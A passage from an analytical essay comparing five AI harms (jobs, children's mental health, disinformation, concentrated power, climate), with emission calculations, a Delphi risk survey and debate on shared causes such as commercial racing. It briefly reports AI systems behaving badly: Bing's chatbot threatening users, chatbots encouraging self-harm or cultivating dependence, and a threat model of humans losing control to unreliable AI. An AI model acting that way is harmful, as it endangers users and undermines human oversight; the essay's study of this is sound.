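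Ordinary chatbot queries use little electricity in total. The IEA considers a hypothetical 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each. These would use 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1 per cent of what data centres use, so someone who stops asking a chatbot for recipes saves almost nothing. Most of the capacity that AI companies plan to build must be for something else, such as training, video or agents, but the companies have not published a breakdown.

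IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of the same report, puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. In November the agency projected slightly more for 2030, roughly 1,000 TWh, in a scenario based on governments' stated policies (Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026)).

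AI accounts for most of the growth. In the earlier projection, data centres full of specialised AI chips more than triple their consumption, to 465 TWh in 2030. That implies they used less than 155 TWh in 2025, under a third of the total, and will add more than 310 TWh by 2030, over two-thirds of the growth.

### From electricity to emissions

To estimate emissions, we multiply electricity use by its carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour. Elsworth and colleagues give an average of 345 grams for the grids that supplied Google's data centres in 2024. Applying this to every data centre in the world gives

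485 billion kilowatt-hours × 0.345 kilograms = 167 million tonnes.

The world emitted about 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from burning fuel in 2024, according to an IEA estimate quoted by PC Gamer. Data centres therefore account for about 0.5 per cent, counting all their work and not just AI. AI-focused data centres used under 155 TWh of electricity and emitted at most 53 million tonnes, or 0.15 per cent, although some AI also runs in ordinary data centres.

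The estimate is probably a little low, because Google's grids seem to be cleaner than average. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia put data centres' emissions at around 180 million tonnes when, by the agency's figures, they used about 415 TWh a year. That is 434 grams per kilowatt-hour, which would give 210 million tonnes for 2025, or 0.6 per cent. The same article gives data centres' share of energy-related emissions as 1.5 per cent, three times too high for 180 million tonnes. That figure may actually be their share of the world's electricity, which is about 1.5 per cent.

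Companies' own figures can look much lower. Google reports 0.03 grams of emissions for the median prompt because it subtracts the clean electricity it buys, which lowers the carbon intensity of its electricity from 345 grams per kilowatt-hour to 94. Without that subtraction, the prompt's electricity would account for about 0.08 grams.

Data centres' share of global carbon dioxide emissions is small, at half a per cent, but it is growing. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports the IEA's latest projection, in which these emissions grow more slowly than electricity use because the supply becomes cleaner. The agency expects them to reach around 350 million tonnes by 2035, equal to 1 per cent of today's global total. Evans (2026) reports in Carbon Brief that the world's carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. If they have, data centres will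 be adding emissions while other sectors reduce theirs, and those sectors will have to cut faster to compensate.

### Water, air and electricity bills

Many data centres evaporate water to keep their chips cool. Elsworth and colleagues at Google put this water use at 0.26 millilitres for the median prompt, about five drops. In *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimated 10 to 50 millilitres for a response from GPT-3, a much older model. They assumed 17 times as much electricity per request as Google measured, and also counted the water that power stations use. The harm depends on location, since a desert town can spare less water than one with a large river.

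Local air pollution from data centres comes mainly from gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides that irritate the lungs. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counts 47 gigawatts of planned gas generation at American data centres. Of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. But only about a fifth of the gas projects have started clearing land or building, and distance alone does not show how much pollution residents would breathe.

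Data centres can push other customers' bills up or down. If a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer helps to pay the grid's fixed costs, but if the grid has none, everyone may have to pay for new power stations. The IEA found that American states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 did not generally see larger price rises. But state averages can hide local effects. In the region that includes Virginia's cluster of data centres, the price paid to power companies for promising future capacity reached its legal limit in two successive auctions. The region's market monitor named expected demand from data centres as a key reason.

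### Why efficiency has not reduced the total

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That cost includes chips as well as power, but energy per task has fallen just as fast. The median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, and the IEA estimates that energy efficiency generally improves tenfold a year or more. Even so, electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025.

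If each task took a tenth of the energy and the total still rose by half, AI must have done about 15 times as much work. The IEA reports that the major providers had three times as many active users as a year before, so work per user would have risen about fivefold. This calculation is crude because the data centres also train models, but a fivefold increase is plausible because people are switching from short questions to agents and video.

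Part of this growth happened because AI became cheaper. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. The same can happen with AI. A law firm that pays a dollar to have AI check a contract might check only its 1,000 largest. If the price falls to ten cents, the firm might check all 20,000. If the energy per contract has also fallen tenfold, the total energy used for checking contracts doubles.

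Low prices are only one cause of AI's electricity use. Models can now do work they could not do two years ago, and agents can run all night without anyone waiting for an answer, so human attention no longer limits their use. The IEA adds that competition and users' expectations lead companies to offer a more powerful model than a task needs. Data centre operators also have limited reason to save electricity because it costs them little compared with the chips.

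### What AI could save in other sectors

The IEA estimated in 2025 that existing uses of AI could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if companies adopted them widely. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency's estimate that this would be around 5 per cent of energy-related emissions. The agency expects data centres worldwide to emit 350 million tonnes that year, which a quarter of the possible savings would offset. RiEnergia gives a higher projection of 500 million tonnes if people adopt AI rapidly, and offsetting that would take just over a third of the savings.

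The 1,400 million tonnes would come from sectors that consume energy, chiefly industry, transport and buildings. The case is clearest in industry, where the IEA thinks AI could lower energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points in energy-intensive businesses. Their thin profit margins give owners good reason to try it. In transport, software can plan shorter routes and smoother driving, but people also travel more when journeys are easier and cheaper.

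AI can also reduce emissions from electricity generation by helping grid operators use more wind and solar power, predict equipment failures and send more electricity along existing lines. The IEA projects that data centres will cause about 2 per cent of the power sector's emissions in 2035. If AI cut the rest of the sector's emissions by a little over 2 per cent, it would offset the data centres' emissions.

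None of these savings is assured, because they depend on thousands of factories, hauliers and grid operators changing how they work, whereas a data centre causes emissions from the day it opens. In an IEA survey of energy companies, the largest barrier to using more AI was a lack of digital skills. Many also lack usable data, and policies that open up electricity data cover only 10 per cent of the world's consumption. The estimate covers uses of AI that already exist, so it supports spreading those uses more than it supports training larger models.

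AI could also raise emissions outside data centres by making other activity cheaper. If it makes the economy grow faster, people will buy more goods, flights and heating. The IEA estimates that this extra growth could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. It puts the possible energy savings from AI at about 3 per cent of the energy that consumers and businesses use. If every company adopted every measure, the savings would exceed the extra demand at the low end of that range but not at the high end. AI also helps oil and gas companies find and extract fuel, and if that makes fuel cheaper, people will burn more of it.

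### Power sources, grids and the pace of building

Two data centres that use the same amount of electricity can have very different emissions. Kitson reports that by 2030 the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60 per cent of the electricity for large data centres in the United States, coal to supply nearly half in China, and renewables to supply around 70 per cent in the European Union. A gas plant emits roughly 400 grams per kilowatt-hour and a coal plant roughly 900. At those rates, a data centre that draws one gigawatt all year would cause about 2.1 million tonnes of emissions from gas in the United States and 3.9 million from coal in China. In the European Union it would cause at most 1.1 million, if gas supplied everything that renewables did not.

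Technology companies have signed contracts for renewable electricity equal to almost half of what data centres consume. A contract reduces emissions if it leads to a wind farm that would not otherwise be built. If a data centre buys the output of an old nuclear plant, the plant's previous customers may have to use electricity from gas instead, which raises total emissions even though the data centre reports none.

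Grid policy influences which fuel developers choose. In many places they wait five to ten years for a connection, which is why some plan to burn gas on site. The IEA calculates that existing grids could accommodate all the data centres it expects by 2035 if operators reduced their demand for 9 to 88 hours a year. That would avoid building many power stations that would run only at peak times. Operators are reluctant because idle chips are expensive and customers can claim penalties for interruptions. Regulators could persuade some by offering faster connections to those who agree to cut their use at peak times.

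IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable generation worldwide will grow by about 1,000 TWh every year, roughly twice the demand that data centres will add in five years. But much of this new power will be in the wrong place for a data centre that opens in Virginia next year, because a major power line takes much longer to build than the one or two years a developer can need for a data centre. Any renewable power that does go to data centres also cannot replace coal elsewhere. If new gas plants supply the data centres instead, those plants could keep running for decades.

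Shortages of memory chips, transformers and gas turbines are already slowing data centre construction. So is local opposition, which blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth 98 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2025. Delays give the grid time to catch up with demand, but a developer who gives up on one site may build on another with dirtier electricity, which can increase emissions.

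## How the five harms compare in severity, evidence and urgency

The five harms are hard to compare because some are much easier to measure than others. A data centre's electricity use can be metered, but there is no direct way to measure how many teenagers a chatbot has harmed or how close a country is to a coup. Tonnes of carbon dioxide, lost jobs and changed votes also have no common unit. Saeri and colleagues tried to get round this with a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks on a single scale.

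### One scale for 24 risks

The experts rated the risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might do by late 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The middle level, "substantial", could mean 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of 1 million to 100 million dollars. "Severe" harm went up to a million deaths or 10 billion dollars, and catastrophic harm began at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars.

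They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but do nothing more about AI's risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 18.0 per cent for the centralisation of power and 12.8 per cent for false information. Both were among the five risks with the highest average severity, along with dangerous AI capabilities (21.5 per cent), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0 per cent) and competition between developers (16.6 per cent).

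Mitigations lowered the figure for false information to below 10 per cent. Only five risks stayed above that level. Three of them are everyday harms: environmental harm (12 per cent), inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), and power (11 per cent). The other two are dangerous capabilities and weapons, both at 12 per cent.

Two risks can have the same average severity but very different chances of catastrophe. A risk equally likely to cause substantial or severe harm averages 3.5, and so does one equally likely to cause minor or catastrophic harm. In the study, power averaged 3.47 and false information 3.44, although the experts thought catastrophe noticeably more likely from power. That difference is uncertain, because the 95 per cent intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap, at 12 to 25 per cent for power and 9 to 18 per cent for false information.

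### How far to trust the ratings

The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and only a fifth of these completed the survey. Others volunteered, and they are probably more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. Each expert also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people who have spent years studying a risk, such as monopolies, are likely to think it matters. This could distort the order of the risks, because there is no reason to assume that every field exaggerates equally.

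Concern about concentrated power extends beyond the specialists. When all the experts, whatever their field, chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 per cent included power. Only the combined category of weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

Eighty experts rated concentrated power, 71 rated false information, 66 rated inequality and unemployment, and only 34 rated environmental harm. On a panel of 34, one expert who raises an estimate by 34 points raises the average by one point, which is the difference between environmental harm and concentrated power in the mitigated scenario.

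Forecasters give much lower odds. Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments in which the estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Those tournaments defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths rather than one million, which explains some of the gap. But earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The Delphi percentages are therefore probably too high, and the order of the risks is more useful than the figures.

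The order depends in turn on how the researchers divided the subject into categories. "Power centralisation" includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the 18 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. One expert justified a rating by citing the ten largest companies' share of the American stock market, and another by citing the start-ups that large companies might drive out of business.

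Disinformation, by contrast, is split across several risks. "False information" covers only errors that AI spreads inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation is a separate risk, which 22.1 per cent of the experts put among their top three concerns, and the loss of a shared reality is another, which 21.6 per cent chose. Between about 22 and 44 per cent chose at least one of these two, depending on how many chose both. The higher figure would be far more than chose weapons.

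The scale also puts very different losses at the same level. Its catastrophic level for democracy is "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", while the authoritarian takeover of one country counts only as severe. But one expert pointed out that financial losses would reach the catastrophic level if a million software engineers who earn 100,000 dollars each were out of work for a year, which could happen while society as a whole was flourishing.

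A smaller flaw affects jobs in particular. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from 10 billion to 100 billion dollars but left the top of the severe level at 10 billion, so losses between those figures fit neither level. Suppose 400,000 Americans a year graduate in the subjects most exposed to AI, with starting pay of 50,000 dollars, and AI permanently lowers their earnings by the 13 per cent that the Census economists measured. Each would lose 6,500 dollars a year. Over five years, the five graduating classes would lose a total of 39 billion dollars, and an expert who expected that loss would have had to guess which level to choose.

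### Where children's mental health went

Children's mental health is not listed among the 24 risks or the ten areas of harm on the severity scale, which include property damage, privacy and democratic norms. Some experts still raised it under three of the risks. One mentioned harm to children under toxic content, another linked suicides to the loss of human agency, and a third cited Adam Raine's death as a result of competition between developers.

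The closest match is "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties. It ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may overrate conspicuous risks outside their own field, or that they care about things the scale does not fully capture.

The second explanation is convincing here. Depression in a million teenagers has no obvious place on the scale unless some of them die or somebody works out the cost. Deaths do count, but they could hardly reach the threshold for catastrophe. Suppose chatbots doubled the suicide rate among the 8.2 million young Americans who ask them for mental health advice. At the base rate assumed earlier, 10 in 100,000, that would mean 820 more deaths a year and 4,100 in five years. This would rank only as severe on the scale, the same level as a loss of $200 million.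 So 20th place is weak evidence that the harm is small.

### A small share of emissions and a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe

The experts' judgements differ most from the measurements on climate. Data centres built for AI cause at most 0.15 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, yet the experts thought that, with mitigations in place, catastrophe from environmental harm was about as likely as catastrophe from weapons. On the scale, catastrophic environmental damage ranges from the devastation of a continent to global ecological collapse. AI's emissions could not cause damage that severe by 2030.

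They could, however, pass the financial threshold. If these data centres' electricity use grows steadily from 155 TWh in 2025 to the 465 TWh that the International Energy Agency projects for 2030, they would use about 1,570 TWh in those five years. Generating that electricity would emit about 540 million tonnes at the carbon intensity of Google's grids. If each tonne eventually did $200 of damage, the total would be $108 billion. Most of that damage would come after 2030, and it would be spread too thinly for anyone to call it a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

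One expert could therefore reasonably answer close to zero and another close to 100 per cent, and the average of 12 per cent may mix the two readings. Other experts may have rated the state of the environment rather than AI's contribution to it. One called it a top risk that "was already severe without AI". Experts also commented on water, land and strained electricity grids, which carbon figures don't include.

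The measurements are clearly a better guide than the ratings to the present size of AI's emissions. The ratings add the experts' doubt that cheap measures would do much about AI's future demand for energy. Even this is tentative, because risks that start with high ratings have further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues cannot separate that effect from a belief that some risks are easier to reduce.

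### Counting incidents

Counting actual cases would avoid the need for opinions. Since November 2020, the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, has collected more than 1,200 cases in which AI did harm or nearly did. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on more than 200 of them to describe how AI harms people. Some of the harm is intentional. Developers build systems to do damage, such as apps that make fake nude pictures of real women, or users misuse ordinary systems, or hackers attack them. In other cases, the AI malfunctions or its human supervisors fail to catch a mistake. A system can also work as its developers intended and still do damage where it is used, which Hoffmann calls integration harm.

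These case histories explain how a harm happens better than ratings do, but the number of cases is a poor guide to which harm is largest. The database relies on journalists, so an event must be interesting enough to report, and somebody must be able to trace the damage to an AI system.

The fake picture of the Pentagon clearly meets both conditions. So does a teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot, even if a court later decides that the chatbot did not cause it. A job that an employer never advertised is not an event, and neither is a year of emissions. Hoffmann lists energy use and the effects of AI companions on relationships among the harms that such a database can't easily capture. The database covers concentrated power only in part, because it includes online marketplaces accused of rigging their search results to favour their own brands, but can't record the gradual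 growth of a company's influence, which has no single date.

Suppose an AI error costs one family 100,000 dollars, while data centres add a dollar a year to each of ten million electricity bills. The higher bills total 10 million dollars a year, 100 times the family's loss, but the family's loss is easier to report because a newspaper can name and photograph the victims.

Trends in the count are also hard to interpret. The database gained 279 incidents in roughly the first nine months of 2025, more than a fifth of its total. More people were using AI by then, and more reporters were looking for stories about it, so the increase does not show that a given use of AI had become more dangerous.

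### What the public puts first

Protecting workers is near the top of the American public's priorities for government action on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026. About eight in ten thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. The parties differed more on whether to prioritise limiting environmental harm. The poll asked what the government should prioritise, which is not quite the same as what people fear, since someone can worry about emissions without wanting the government to deal with them.

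*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) finds that younger people also fear AI will take jobs and that their concern about the technology is rising. Economists have found the clearest fall in hiring among this group, so the fear has some basis.

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. This result doesn't show how they would rank AI's own emissions, which are a tiny part of climate change.

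Answers to polls about AI catastrophe depend heavily on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so by themselves. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each, though the size of each group varied with the wording. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 per cent took it. It is therefore fairly certain that more Americans dislike AI than like it, but much less certain which harm they think is worst.

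### The five harms side by side

Each harm has a different kind of evidence behind it, so the entries under "present size" below are not in comparable units.

| Harm | Best evidence | Present size | Direction | Reversibility | Who bears it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Payroll and government records | In US payroll data, employment at ages 22 to 25 is down 19 per cent in exposed occupations relative to others; graduate unemployment has not jumped | Gap widening in the United States; no general gap in Norway | Partial: early losses in pay shrink with experience | Mainly people starting a career | How much of the gap AI caused |
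| Children's mental health | Case records, surveys and short trials, mostly of adults | About 8 million young Americans have asked chatbots for advice; number harmed unknown | Use rising; trend in harm unknown | Deaths are permanent; dependence may not be | Probably a minority who are already distressed | Whether heavy use causes distress or follows from it |
| Disinformation | Large randomised experiments | One conversation can move opinion by around 10 points, mostly for a few months; effect on elections unknown | AI advertising rising sharply | Opinions largely drift back; lost trust may not return | Voters and the people whom fakes depict | How many people persuasive AI reaches |
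| Concentrated power | Market and spending records; for coups, argument | Three companies take 67 per cent of cloud spending; no known AI-enabled coup | Spending rising, but rivals catch up within months | Markets can change; a seized state may be very hard to recover | Customers, workers and citizens | Whether AI can replace the people a plotter needs |
| Climate | Electricity data and known emission rates | Data centres cause about 0.5 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions, AI-focused ones at most 0.15 per cent | Rising | Poor: carbon dioxide lasts for centuries and gas plants for decades | Everyone, including future generations | Future demand, and how much AI saves elsewhere |

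Climate harm is the best measured of the five, and the measurements show a modest effect. The evidence on coups is the weakest, but a coup could do more damage than the other four harms combined. A government that acted only on what it could measure would therefore focus on power stations and neglect the risk of a coup by its army.

### Why the order keeps changing

None of the five harms ranks highest on all three of severity, evidence and urgency, so which one comes first depends on how much weight each criterion gets. To rank them, a government has to decide how to weigh a death against a lost salary, and a likely small loss against an unlikely enormous one.

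Converting the harms into dollars shows how these choices affect the ranking. At 200 dollars a tonne, AI-focused data centres did at most about 11 billion dollars of climate damage in 2025. In the example of the graduates, losses reach 13 billion dollars a year once five classes are working, which is more than the climate damage. But if AI caused only a third of the fall in earnings, the losses are about 4 billion dollars, which is less. Some of the lost pay also stays with employers or reaches customers as lower prices, whereas nobody gains from the damage carbon dioxide does. On the other hand, a government that counted only harm to its own citizens would leave out most of the climate damage.

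Suppose the same government values preventing a death at 10 million dollars. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among the young people who ask them for advice by 5 per cent, the 41 extra deaths a year would count as 410 million dollars, far below the figures for jobs or climate. If they doubled the rate, the figure would be 8.2 billion. If they lowered it by 5 per cent, the effect would be a benefit of AI. Current evidence cannot rule out either the 5 per cent rise or the 5 per cent fall, and the calculation ignores all distress that does not end in death.

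The figure for concentrated power varies even more. Suppose losing a democracy would cost its people 30 trillion dollars, roughly a year of American output, and the risk is spread over 25 years. The expected loss is then 1.2 billion dollars a year if the chance of a successful coup is one in a thousand, and 150 billion, more than ten times the figure for jobs, if it is one in eight. Both probabilities come from the earlier three-step argument about coups. Disinformation can't be ranked this way because there is no accepted dollar value for a changed vote or for a citizen who no longer believes genuine recordings.

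Many people would also reject adding up dollars like this. Climate damage of $11 billion is less than $1.50 for each person on Earth, while a suicide can devastate a family. Someone who thinks society should first prevent the worst harm to any one person would put children's mental health at the top, even if the total were small.

The harms rank differently again by urgency. A company can change its chatbot for every user within days, so a year's delay in protecting children allows only that year's harm, though any deaths are permanent. Governments can partly compensate graduates later. The effects of persuasion mostly fade within months, so action against it matters most just before an election. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, a gas plant that supplies a data centre with one gigawatt all year emits about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 105 million over 30 years. Finding an alternative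 before construction begins could avoid much of that. Precautions against a coup are useful only beforehand, because the courts and elections that might reverse it may no longer work afterwards.

A ranking by severity also leaves out whether anyone can reduce the harm. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. They note that decision-makers might want to focus on severe risks that available tools can reduce.

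Waiting can improve the evidence, but more for some harms than for others. Two or three more years of payroll data should make AI's part in the jobs gap clearer, whereas the first conclusive evidence about the risk of coups might be a successful one.

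## What it means to say that the harms share a root cause

If AI's harms share one root cause, a government might not have to choose which of them to address, because weakening the cause would reduce them all. But people who speak of a root cause disagree about what it is, and some mean only that AI makes older problems worse.

### Causes, conditions and amplifiers

A common cause is one factor that contributes to several harms, so that weakening it would reduce each of them. AI itself is a common cause only in the trivial sense that without AI there would be no harms from AI. Its existence is a background condition, like the oxygen in a house fire, which doesn't explain why one house burned and the one next door did not. Nor does the existence of AI explain why the same language model can teach one teenager algebra and encourage another to drop all her friends. A useful common cause has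 to be something that could change while AI went on existing, such as how early companies release their models or who pays when a model does damage.

An amplifier makes an existing problem worse. Brauner and Chan describe a health-care algorithm that discriminated against Black patients because it used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of need. Racism had led the health system to spend less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed. Correcting the algorithm would stop it from spreading that injustice, but would not remove the racism. If a country had 1,000 fake news stories a month before chatbots and has 1,500 now, AI accounts for at most a third of them. No reform of AI companies would get rid of the other 1,000.

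Harms can also cause one another. If AI replaces many workers, and they lose political influence because they can no longer strike, job losses will concentrate power. Protecting jobs would then limit both harms, even if they had nothing else in common.

### Removing one factor at a time

We can test a proposed common cause by imagining an otherwise identical world without it and asking how much smaller each harm would be. Suppose that 100 in every million chatbot conversations with teenagers are damaging, and that only 60 would be if companies were under no pressure to release models early. The pressure then accounts for 40 per cent of that harm. Suppose also that removing the pressure would cut data centres' emissions by only 2 per cent. It would then contribute to both harms, but too little to the emissions to be called their root cause.

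Whether something counts as the root cause can depend on which other causes are still present. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They go faster than would be best for the three of them together because there is a commercial prize for arriving first, and because each counts only its own loss from a catastrophe that would ruin all three. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if they race and 4.1 per cent if a common rule sets their pace.

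Removing the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between those two figures. But when Gan averages over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for only 65 per cent, which implies that removing it second closes less than 40 per cent. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger. Once it counts all of the danger, the prize has less influence on its speed, so removing the prize achieves less. Anyone who says that competition causes 90 per cent of a harm should therefore say what they assume about its other causes.

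Gan's model assumes how fast laboratories race and then sets the prize's importance at the level that explains that speed, so its percentages are not evidence that real laboratories race mainly for the prize. The 75 per cent chance comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25 per cent instead, the average share for the prize falls to 44 per cent. The model covers only catastrophe, so its figures do not apply to jobs or children's mental health.

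The larger a factor is, the harder it is to imagine removing it while keeping everything else the same. Without any hope of profit, investors would not have paid for most of today's data centres, and nearly all of AI's harms would be smaller, along with its benefits. Commerce in general is therefore close to a background condition. The pressure to release a model before a rival does is a better candidate for a common cause, because it could weaken while companies continued to sell AI.

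### Unreliable systems and weak accountability

Brauner and Chan think present harms and the risk of extinction share several causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. They also blame competitive pressure and limited accountability, which lead organisations to use unreliable systems without enough safety checks. They write that Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. They think the same pressures will push organisations to give more capable systems more control over companies and armies, and that humanity could lose control of its future if those systems still don't behave as intended.

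The technical cause fits some of the five harms much better than others. A chatbot that never encouraged self-harm would be safer for teenagers. But an employer who uses AI instead of hiring a junior accountant wants AI that works, and more reliable AI would probably replace more accountants. Somebody plotting a coup would also prefer AI that always obeyed its owner. Solving the technical problem could therefore make job loss and concentrated power worse, so that problem cannot be the root cause of all five harms.

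Competition does not explain one of the essay's own examples well. Brauner and Chan say the Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI in the name of efficiency, but a tax authority has no competitors. Weak accountability is a better explanation, since the families the authority wrongly accused had little power to make it stop. This is consistent with the essay's claim that several root causes contribute to many of AI's harms. Brauner and Chan also accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

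### Profitable automation that makes society poorer

Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Harms of AI* (2021) that the harms come from how companies and governments develop and use AI, and that the technology itself does not make them inevitable. He thinks AI currently strengthens companies and governments against workers and citizens. In a shorter article making the same argument, he attributes this to the priorities and business models of a few leading technology companies. These companies could have used AI to create new tasks for workers, but have mostly used it to automate existing ones.

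Cheaper production normally benefits society, so this argument needs to explain why companies would automate too much. Acemoglu's explanation is that a worker's wage can be higher than what their time is worth elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but could produce only $20 an hour in another job, and a machine that does the same work costs $25 an hour. The company saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, but the worker moves to the other job and loses $10, so together they are $5 an hour worse off. If the other job were worth $28 an hour, the worker would lose only $2, and together they would be $3 better off. How much automation is excessive therefore depends on how well displaced workers do afterwards.

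Acemoglu extends the argument to consumers and voters. Companies can use personal data to find out when people are most likely to buy on impulse. People who share their data also reveal things about their friends without the friends' consent. Social media platforms sell advertising, so they try to keep users hooked, and this has contributed to political polarisation. Automation may also weaken democracy by making employers less dependent on workers.

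The argument is mainly theoretical. *Harms of AI* acknowledges there was "no conclusive evidence" that these harms were imminent or substantial. Acemoglu thought it useful to understand them anyway, before they became hard to reverse. The essay appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, so it can explain how profitable AI might do harm but can't measure the harm chatbots have done.

### The race to be first

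In *AI in Society*, the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that also campaigns against addictive social media, blames the harms on a race between companies to dominate the market and be the first to build artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. It connects this race to damage in five areas: relationships, work, the distribution of power, people's shared sense of what is true, and human control over AI.

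The link is most specific for chatbots. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap*, companies have found that emotionally dependent users keep chatting, which supplies more data and so makes the product more powerful. That gives companies a reason to build chatbots that imitate intimacy. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues made a similar but more cautious point, calling competition "a major factor" among many reasons chatbots tell users whatever will keep them talking.

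The Center's co-founder Tristan Harris thinks such incentives are enough to predict what AI will do. In *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media* (2024), he argues that anyone who had looked closely at social media platforms' drive to hold people's attention could have foreseen the damage, and that the pressure to be first to market makes AI's effects just as predictable. But researchers still dispute how much social media has harmed the average teenager, so it is a weaker precedent than Harris supposes. Incentives can also conflict. A company that wants teenagers to keep chatting also wants to avoid lawsuits and angry parents, and we can't tell from its motives alone which will prevail.

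Harris also describes generative AI as worsening problems that already existed online. If so, much of the older damage would remain even if the race ended.

Bengio and colleagues make a more limited claim. They describe many of the same pressures as a market failure, in which companies' incentives lead them to do less about a risk than would be best for society. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace, and one that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Countries can face the same choice. But Bengio and colleagues list market failure as only one of four kinds of difficulty in managing AI's risks. The others are information that developers keep from outsiders, institutions that are slow or poorly coordinated, and gaps in scientific understanding, which would prevent even a company with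 perfect incentives from fully explaining why its model gave a particular answer.

### The commercial explanation, step by step

Together, these accounts suggest an argument that we can call the commercial explanation:

1. AI companies gain users, revenue and market position by growing and moving quickly.
2. Much of the resulting harm falls on other people.
3. Competition punishes a company that holds back.
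4. The law does not correct this.
5. Therefore AI's harms share a cause, and they also share a remedy, which is to change these incentives.

The conclusion could be false even if the first four statements are all true. They explain why a company might tolerate harm, but they don't show that this tolerance produces each of the five harms. For example, a government that builds AI for its own army can concentrate power without seeking customers. The argument therefore also needs the premise that commercial pressure contributes substantially to each harm, which requires separate evidence for each one.

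The second premise also treats different victims alike. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that market forces give companies some reason to make products safe for their customers, but less reason to protect anyone else. An unsafe self-driving car, for example, may hit a pedestrian who never chose to buy one. People who suffer from climate change or cannot find a first job are in the pedestrian's position. But a teenager who confides in a chatbot is its user, so the company should lose business if parents learn that the chatbot is dangerous. The problem in that case may be that parents and children cannot judge the danger, rather than that the company can ignore them.

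The third premise, competition, matters mainly for companies that want to be careful. The owner of the factory that empties its waste into a river saves money by not buying a filter, whether or not the factory has competitors. Without competitors, a conscientious owner might buy one, but an indifferent owner would still have no reason to. Either owner would buy the filter if the law made the factory pay for the lost fish. So the second and fourth premises are enough to explain the harm an indifferent company does, and competition may have little to do with it.

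It is also doubtful that a shared cause implies a shared remedy. Two harms might come from the same incentive and still require different laws. A court can examine one teenager's conversations with a chatbot and order the company to pay damages, but it cannot identify the person who would have got a job that nobody advertised.

### Would more competition help?

Critics who blame commercial pressure disagree about whether there should be more AI companies. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) argues that a handful of dominant companies can magnify misinformation, the exploitation of workers, online addiction and other problems. Its main remedy is competition law. The AI Now Institute also blames concentrated power, and distrusts talk of an AI race. If they are right, more competitors should help, because customers could leave a company that treated them badly and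 no single company would have as much political influence.

If racing is the main cause, more competitors could make things worse. In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder, as long as the extra laboratories do not change the industry's total danger at a given level of research. One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that slows all of them, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

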